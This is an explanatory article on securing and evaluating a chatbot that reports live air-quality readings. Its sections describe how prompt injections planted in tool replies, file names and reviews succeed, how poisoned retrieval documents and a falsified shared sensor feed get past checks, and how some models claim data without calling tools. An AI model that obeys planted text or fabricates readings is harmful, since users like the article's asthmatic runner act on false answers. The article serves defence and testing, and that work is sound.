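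Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, defend against hidden instructions by restricting what one model can pass to another. The first model reads the untrusted text but can't take any action. The second model can act, but it receives the first model's findings only as numbers, yes-or-no values or choices from a fixed list. In their shopping example, the first model reduces each customer review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. No injection attack succeeded against this design in three case studies. But a reviewer can still lie, and planted text might cause the first model to give a high score. The paper leaves misleading inputs out of scope.

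For station names, a developer can have the service send a code instead of a name, then look up the name in their own list. Clinical notes are harder to restrict. A model could answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" when asked whether a note mentions a penicillin allergy, but this would lose a doctor's remark that the reaction was only a mild stomach upset.

### How often hidden instructions succeed

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people tried to plant instructions that 13 models would follow. In the scenarios with tools, the planted text appeared in ordinary fields of a tool's reply, such as "message" or "review". In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model took the harmful action without revealing this in its reply to the user.

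Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.8% in scenarios with tools, which are the closest to a live-data chatbot, and lower in scenarios that involved coding or operating a computer screen.

The researchers describe these rates as an upper bound on a model's vulnerability in a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But a real attacker can also try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, at least one of 200 would succeed with a probability of

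$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 63\%$$

In practice, attempts are not independent. Attackers got Opus 4.5 to misbehave at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios, and never in the other 24.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reports higher rates for models that work through a computer's command line. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models, with rates from 3.2% to 41.9%. The planted text could be in a file's name as well as its contents, so a short label can be risky too. These models have far more freedom than a chatbot that only looks up readings. Neither study tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

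Scores like these can also be wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a model with a reported attack success rate of 62.8% and measured 0%. The model read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and declined to follow it every time.

### Planted documents and false claims online

Planting false documents can be very effective against a chatbot that searches a collection of texts. *TRIS* (2026) describes an experiment called PoisonedRAG, in which Zou and colleagues (2025) added five false texts to the collection for each question they targeted. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and they didn't need to change the model.

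Planting a false passage works partly because the search ranks text by how closely it resembles the question, so an attacker can write the passage to rank highly. A database query for one station and one hour doesn't rank by resemblance, so an attacker would have to alter the record or the sensor to change the result.

Almost anyone can add to the open web. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and again a year later. The share of questions they refused to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of false answers rose from 18% to 35%, according to The Decoder. NewsGuard attributes this to live web search, which let the chatbots answer even when the sources were bad. The models also changed during that year, so search may not explain the whole increase.

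More recent results are mixed. In August 2026, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported tests of ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models on false claims circulating online. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, most of them about images and videos. Four of the five models identified a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real, and two of them repeated the mistake after Full Fact had written about it. One false answer linked to fake news articles.

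Thirty-nine is a count of errors, so it isn't comparable with NewsGuard's percentages. Full Fact used the companies' developer interfaces, which may behave differently from the public apps, and both OpenAI and Google raised objections. The false claims were presumably aimed at people rather than chatbots, but a chatbot that retrieves them can repeat them.

Two days later, Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported better results from a test by NPR and NewsGuard. Chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a later report on 22 questions asked daily for ten weeks, found that no model repeated the central falsehood in some of its more sensitive civic questions.

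Chatbots may handle well-known falsehoods more easily because journalists have already published rebuttals that a search can find. Nobody publishes a rebuttal of a single false sensor reading, so the developer's software has to find the evidence against it.

### Signatures and plausible ranges

A data service can digitally sign its records, and the chatbot's software can check the signature. This catches anyone who impersonates the service or alters a record on its way to the chatbot, but not a value that was false before it was signed. If someone did tamper with the Paris thermometer, its readings would still have come from the genuine station. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that technicians from Météo-France, the national weather service, examined the data and inspected the station before the agency filed a complaint.

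Software can also reject values outside a plausible range, such as a negative concentration of particles. That check would have missed the Paris spike, because 18 °C is an ordinary temperature there in April. A limit on how fast readings can change might have caught it, but such a rule can also reject a real change, such as smoke reaching Eastbrook.

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) uses simulated readings of electricity demand to illustrate the problem. The false readings are off by 600 megawatts, about 1.5 times the system's average forecasting error of 403 megawatts. A much smaller change would look like ordinary error, and a much larger one would set off an alarm. A range check therefore limits how far off a false reading can be, but even a small error may be enough to change the chatbot's answer. If the true level at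 Eastbrook Park is 38 µg/m³, a false reading of 33 makes the air appear to be below the runner's limit of 35.

### When neighbouring stations help, and when they don't

Watson and colleagues recommend checking facts against several sources. For a sensor, the software can compare its reading x with the median m of nearby stations and flag the reading when

$$|x - m| > D$$

D is a difference that has been rare in the stations' history. Suppose it is 15 µg/m³ for Eastbrook Park, and wildfire smoke has reached the town. The table shows the real levels and what the chatbot would receive in two invented cases, all in µg/m³.

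| Station | Real level | One station falsified | Shared feed falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbrook Park | 60 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Mill Road | 66 | 66 | 9.9 |
| Harbour | 58 | 58 | 8.7 |
| North School | 61 | 61 | 9.2 |

In the first case, someone has tampered with the sensor at Eastbrook Park, which reports 9. The median of the other three stations is 61, so the software flags the reading for differing by 52. The chatbot can tell the runner what Eastbrook Park reported, that three nearby stations reported between 58 and 66, and that it would be safer to stay indoors. The comparison doesn't prove which station is wrong. A bonfire beside one sensor could also produce a large difference, so someone still has to inspect the sensor.

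In the second case, all four stations send their data through one regional service, which multiplies each reading by a correction factor before publishing it. Someone with access to the service has changed the factor from 1 to 0.15. The median of the neighbours is now 9.2, only 0.2 from the reading at Eastbrook Park, so the check passes and the runner goes out in the smoke.

To pass the check without access to the service, an attacker would have to falsify Eastbrook Park and at least two of its three neighbours. Let q be the chance that someone falsifies any one station, independently of the others, and s the chance that someone falsifies the shared feed. The chance of a false reading that passes is then roughly

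$$P = s + (1-s)(3q^3 - 2q^4)$$

If q is 1%, the part that depends on individual stations is about 3 in a million. Even if s is only 0.1%, the total is about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the shared feed. More stations on the same feed would barely change this. (A determined attacker would target several stations together, so the independence assumption is optimistic.)

The second source therefore has to reach the chatbot by a different route, because two weather apps that agree may both be copying the same feed. A developer could read one station directly or use residents' sensors, though these have larger errors. If each station digitally signed its readings, software could also detect that the regional service had changed them, but it would need a way to recognise legitimate corrections.

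### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Filters and warnings reduce prompt injection but don't eliminate it. On a set of attacks that often succeeded, Nguyen and colleagues found that separate models meant to screen out harmful content still left the success rate at about 44%. Stricter instructions in the prompt cut the rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though they made some models less useful. David C warns against blocking known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword them endlessly.

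He recommends putting more effort into ordinary software that restricts what the system can do. One simple rule is that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A chatbot reading public comments about air quality would then be unable to open the user's medical record. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* describes a growing consensus that software should enforce such rules by checking each tool call after the model proposes it and before it runs, so that they hold even if planted text has changed the model's output.

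Read-only access is a good default for a chatbot that answers questions about measurements, because a deceived model then can't alter the database, though it can still leak what it reads. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* warns that data from one tool can end up in another's inputs. For example, a weather lookup that accepts any text as a place name could send a patient's details to an outside company. Restricting the lookup to a list of towns would prevent this.

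Permissions also can't stop a harmful use of an allowed action. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, the planted text gets an email assistant to mark a message about an important deadline as read, so the user misses it. An assistant that sorts email may need permission to mark messages as read. Permissions don't control what a chatbot writes, either. A deceived model with read-only access to a single air-quality tool could still tell the runner that the air is clean, so the software should display the fetched reading beside the model's answer.

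## Testing a system before relying on it

One published system closely resembles the Eastbrook chatbot. Pan and Nipu (2025), in *LLM-enhanced Air Quality Monitoring Interface via Model Context Protocol*, describe a website that stores readings of particles, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When a user asks "How's the weather this hour?", a model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, fetches the latest readings through MCP and summarises them. Six experts scored 15 of the system's answers from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers credit grounding the answers in live data with "virtually eliminating hallucinations".

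| Criterion | Average score | Weighted kappa | Average gap between two experts | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.78 | 0.098 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Completeness | 4.82 | 0.077 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| No hallucination | 4.84 | 0.234 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Usefulness | 4.74 | 0.058 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The last column is calculated from the averages, assuming that every score was a 4 or a 5. An average of 4.78 over 90 scores then means 20 fours and 70 fives, and two scores drawn at random from those 90 would differ by 0.35 on average.

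### High scores with low agreement

*Kappa* measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If a is the share of items on which they agree and e is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e}$$

Suppose two experts score answers at random without reading them, each giving a 5 to 90% of answers and a 4 to the rest. They will both give a 5 to 81% of answers and both give a 4 to 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. Their kappa is still zero, because kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. When the scale has more than two scores, weighted kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

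Pan and Nipu attribute their low kappas to the "kappa paradox", in which kappa can be low when nearly all scores are high, even though the raters mostly agree. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three people classify 57 medical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities. Agreement was 84%, but kappa was only 0.042. They recommend using Gwet's AC1 instead, which was 0.881 for the same ratings.

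However, AC1 can be misleadingly high. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) describes two raters who each give 90% positive ratings and disagree as often as those rates allow, yet their AC1 is 0.76. In the example of the 57 trials, the evaluators agreed on the common category but disagreed on the rare one, with one finding no community trials and the others finding four and six. The low kappa reflected this disagreement.

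When a chatbot is usually right, a model that checks its answers can agree with human reviewers on most of them and still miss most of the wrong ones. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) compared two models' verdicts on 130 short texts with those of human annotators. GPT-5 agreed with the humans 93.8% of the time, but it caught only one of the eight texts they had rejected, so its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed 96.2% of the time, caught six of the eight, and had a kappa of 0.69.

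So the researchers' reply is half right. The low kappas don't mean that the air-quality answers were bad, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes the statistician Helena Kraemer and her colleagues on how hard it is to get high reliability when the rated items are all alike. But the experts agreed only that the answers were good in general. On accuracy, they disagreed about as much as if their scores had been shuffled among the answers. They agreed somewhat more on hallucination.

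If one expert marks an answer down for an invented value and five give it full marks, either the one is mistaken or the five missed an error. An average of 4.84 doesn't show which. Checking the answer against the stored sensor reading would, but the paper doesn't report whether the experts could see it. A better test would give them the readings and include some answers with known errors, to find out whether they notice the errors.

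### Fifteen answers and no comparison

The study also didn't test DeepSeek without retrieval, so it can't show how much retrieval reduced hallucination. Without its tools, DeepSeek might have invented a temperature for "this hour", or it might have replied that it had no access to the sensors. If it had usually given that reply, retrieval would have had little hallucination to eliminate.

Fifteen answers are also too few to rule out frequent errors, even if all of them had been flawless. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the formula for small medical trials in which nobody suffers the side effect of interest. With n independent cases and no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate at 95% confidence is

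$$\pi_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Flawless answers | True error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that gets one answer in six wrong still has about a 6% chance of answering 15 questions without a mistake. For larger samples, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut that drug-safety specialists call the "rule of 3". If a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives an approximate upper limit on the true error rate, with 95% confidence. That limit is 1% for 300 answers with no errors, and a single error raises it to about 1.6%.

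The test cases have to be independent. If six experts each score the same 15 answers, the test has 90 scores but only 15 cases. Three hundred questions about one station on one morning aren't independent either, because the answers could all be right or all be wrong depending on a single record.

### Real questions and saved readings

A developer should start with questions people have asked, keeping the original wording and spelling mistakes. If the chatbot has no users yet, questions sent to the weather service or the clinic's front desk are a reasonable substitute. The test questions should cover different stations, seasons and times of day, with extra questions where a mistake would be dangerous. Bug reports are another good source. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) took its failure types from public reports of software faults, including one about a model that claimed to have data without calling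 the tool.

The correct answer to "How bad is the air now?" changes every hour, so the tester can't write an answer key in advance. Benchmarks for MCP have dealt with this in different ways:

- *MCP-Universe* (2025) uses small programs that fetch the current correct value when they grade an answer.
- *LiveMCP-101* (2025) runs a second agent alongside the one being tested. It follows a plan that people have already checked, and its output serves as the answer key for that moment.
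- *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) grades the record of what the agent did instead of its final reply, so the test still works after the data change.

For readings, it is simplest to save the source's raw response when the question is asked, along with the tool call, the answer, and the model and prompt versions. The tester can then grade the answer later without fetching a new value, which might be more recent than the one the chatbot saw. The saved response doesn't show whether the source was accurate, so the tester also needs a second source, such as a nearby station, for at least some of the questions.

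### The same model, with and without data

The tester then runs the paired test described earlier, in which the same model answers every question with and without its tools. The model should decline to answer when it has no data, so the tester counts false answers and keeps the two answers to each question together.

Suppose that on 300 questions, a model gives 90 false answers without data and 12 with data, a net reduction of 78. If only seven of the 12 questions were among the original 90, retrieval removed 83 false answers and introduced five new ones, on questions the model had previously declined to answer. Those five are worth examining closely because a user has more reason to believe a number that comes with a station name and a time.

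The tester should also check that the model called the tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts fabrications made without a tool call separately, because better data cannot fix them.

### Scoring each step

A wrong answer can come from any of the four steps in the chain described at the start: the query, the data, the reporting or the inference. The tester works through them in order and stops at the first failure. These are invented results for 300 questions:

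| Step | What the tester compares | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The tool call with the place, quantity and period the user needed | 270 of 300 | 90% |
| Data | The record with a second source and the rules on age and quality | 261 of 270 | 97% |
| Reporting | Numbers, units and times in the answer with the record | 256 of 261 | 98% |
| Inference | Comparisons, causes and advice with the approved guidance | 225 of 256 | 88% |

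Only 225 of the 300 answers (75%) are sound throughout. A company could truthfully advertise the 98%, which is the kind of figure reported for DataGemma. The developer of this system should work on queries and advice first, because they account for 61 of the 75 failures, and leave the reporting step for later.

If a tester stops at the first failure, the later steps go untested on the hardest questions. After a bad query, the tester can insert the correct record by hand and let the model continue. The 16 questions used for the overreach score are a useful starting point for testing the inference step.

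### Questions with no answer and faults on purpose

Most ordinary test questions have answers, so they show little about what the chatbot does when there is no answer. The test set should include questions about pollutants that no station measures, towns outside the network, and tomorrow's readings. The tester should then deliberately break some of the data, which engineers call *fault injection*.

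Mazumder and Lia's workbench, AgentCheck, tests a system through MCP. It records every tool response during a normal run, then replays the run with one response changed. After the developer adds a fix, it replays the same fault. Across five set-ups, models passed 92% of tests with visible faults such as timeouts and error messages, but under half of those with old, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. The researchers wrote all the tests in this second group and advise treating the result as a hypothesis. Each fault also had only ten tests, and a model that passes all ten could still fail up to 26% of the time, by Carter and Woolson's formula.

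For the Eastbrook chatbot, the faults and the responses that would count as a pass might be:

| Fault | Pass |
|---|---|
| The reading is from yesterday | Gives its time and doesn't use it for advice about now |
| The value is missing | States that there is no reading |
| Two stations report 9 and 66 | Reports both and doesn't silently choose one |
| The record is for another town | Rejects it or names the town |
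| The value is wrong but plausible | Detects it only if other evidence is available |

Every version of the chatbot should face the same faults at the same points, so that differences in scores don't come from luck. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does this by fixing the random seeds. It applies the fault rate to each tool call, so tasks with more calls tend to get more faults. At a rate of 10%, a question that takes five calls has a 41% chance of at least one fault.

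The last row of the table needs careful interpretation. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted false information in 1,191 runs of retail and airline tasks. In 44 runs, the model relied on the false information and evidence against it also appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the model first used the affected fact in only 17 of those runs, and too late to prevent that first use in the other 27.

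The two failures need different repairs. If the chatbot fetched readings of 9 from Eastbrook Park and 66 from Mill Road and still told the runner that the air was clean, it ignored a contradiction. If it never fetched the Mill Road reading, it lacked the data that contradicted its answer, and the developer should have software fetch the neighbouring station's reading every time.

### What more abstention costs

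No single score captures how good a system is, because a chatbot can avoid nearly all errors by refusing nearly all questions. Besides coverage (the share of questions with usable data), a test report needs at least these figures:

- *Accuracy when answering* is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions answered.
- The *harmful error rate* is the number of wrong answers that could lead to serious harm, divided by all questions.

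The tester has to decide which errors count as harmful before seeing the results. For a runner with asthma, reporting dirty air as clean would count, while reporting clean air as dirty would only lead them to skip a run.

Here are invented results for 1,000 questions, with the same chatbot set to three levels of caution. Coverage is 90% each time.

| Setting | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Of these, harmful | Accuracy when answering | Harmful error rate |
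|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 950 | 855 | 95 | 19 | 90% | 1.9% |
| Careful | 800 | 760 | 40 | 8 | 95% | 0.8% |
| Very careful | 400 | 396 | 4 | 1 | 99% | 0.1% |

The very careful chatbot is the most accurate, but it gives fewer than half as many correct answers as the bold one. Going from bold to careful loses 95 correct answers and prevents 11 harmful errors, or about nine correct answers lost per error prevented. Going from careful to very careful loses 364 correct answers and prevents seven harmful errors, or 52 per error. That trade-off might be worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but hardly for questions about a morning run. The bold chatbot also answered at least 50 questions for which it had no usable data. A developer should probably forbid such answers whatever the trade-off.

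### Which checks software can do exactly

Scoring thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so developers often use another language model as a judge. Ordinary code can do much of this work, though. It can check whether the tool call named the right station, whether the number and unit match the saved record, and whether the reading had expired. Mazumder and Lia use fixed rules for pass or fail verdicts and a judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, only to describe how a model failed. Rules also make mistakes. One that searches for "62" will miss "sixty-two" and accept a 62 attached to the wrong hour.

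Model judges do well when answers are short and need little interpretation. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority view of five people on 99 of 100 answers to trivia questions. A model judging answers based on live data also needs the saved record because its own knowledge is static, as *MCP-Universe* points out.

Whole sentences are harder to check. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn structured facts into text, a task close to reporting a sensor record, and scored the texts' faithfulness from 1 to 5. When models scored 108 texts set aside for checking, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 matched the human score exactly 69–71% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 48% of the time. Most of the texts were not in English, which may have made scoring harder.

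The choice of judge also changed the study's main finding. The researchers tested whether models are less faithful to facts that contradict what they have learned. Faithfulness scores for such facts were 0.05 points lower with Kimi as judge and 0.18 points lower with DeepSeek. DeepSeek had looked acceptable on the texts used to tune its instructions, where 81% of its scores were within one point of the human ones. The problem became visible only on the texts kept aside and in the comparison with other judges.

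Other recent measurements show a similar range. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared AI judges with a person on 492 sentences from summaries. The best judge disagreed with the person on 10–14% of the sentences, and the weakest on up to 29%. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 of 102 claims that a human annotator had accepted, while Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient and missed more unsupported claims.

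Human labels can be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-examined summaries on which models and the original human labels disagreed. The reviewers favoured "hallucination" in 83% of cases from one dataset and 73% from another. Some of the models' apparent mistakes are therefore probably errors in the labels.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's errors distort a score. Let θ be the system's true accuracy, q₁ the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and q₀ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The share of answers it accepts will be about

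$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a chatbot that is right 95% of the time scores 87%, and one that is right 50% of the time scores 60%. The judge makes the good system look worse and the bad one look better. Solving for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

To estimate q₁ and q₀, people have to label some answers themselves. In one of the paper's examples, it took about 200 labels to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points.

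Those people could grade the chatbot instead. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested would have given a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. Judges help most when a system is right about half the time. By the paper's formula, if a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a judge must be correct about 96% of the time on both good and bad answers to beat human grading, even with unlimited answers to judge. Few of the judges above come near that on whole sentences. A weaker judge can still pick out suspicious answers for a person to read.

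A developer also can't assume that a language model used to judge answers makes the same mistakes on every system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scores judges on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from another. Correcting the judge's results for both models with a calibration from only one could produce a confident-looking result that favors the worse model. A developer comparing a chatbot with and without live data should therefore have people label a sample of answers from each version.

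### After release

A chatbot that passes every test can fail a month later without any change to its own code. The air-quality service might rename a field, start reporting in milligrams, or replace a sensor. The model's developer might update it, and a newer version can guess more often, as the AA-Omniscience results showed.

Two sets of regular tests can separate these causes. One replays saved tool responses, so the data never change and a drop in the score points to the model, the prompt or the surrounding software. The other tests the data service by sending a few live queries and using software to check the results against a second source. The developer should stay on one model version where the provider allows it, run the full test before switching to a new one, and have people label fresh answers to recalibrate the judge.

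Software can also monitor live traffic, tracking the age of readings, the share of failed calls, the typical value at each station, and how often the chatbot abstains. If readings at Eastbrook Park fall a thousandfold overnight, the unit has probably changed. A sudden drop in abstentions can mean that the system has improved or that the service has begun returning zeros in place of missing values.

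None of this catches a well-formed but wrong answer, so people still need to check a random sample. Complaints won't reveal all of these errors, because a runner who was wrongly told that the air was clean may never find out. Suppose staff check 300 answers a week and the error rate is normally 1%, or about three errors. If an alarm is set to go off at seven or more errors, it would go off by chance about one week in 30 at the normal rate. If the true rate rose to 3%, it would go off in about 80% of weeks, so the developer would usually know within two weeks.

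The saved records then show which step failed. If the advice has got worse, the chatbot can keep showing readings without the advice. If the source is at fault, the chatbot should stop using its readings until someone repairs it.
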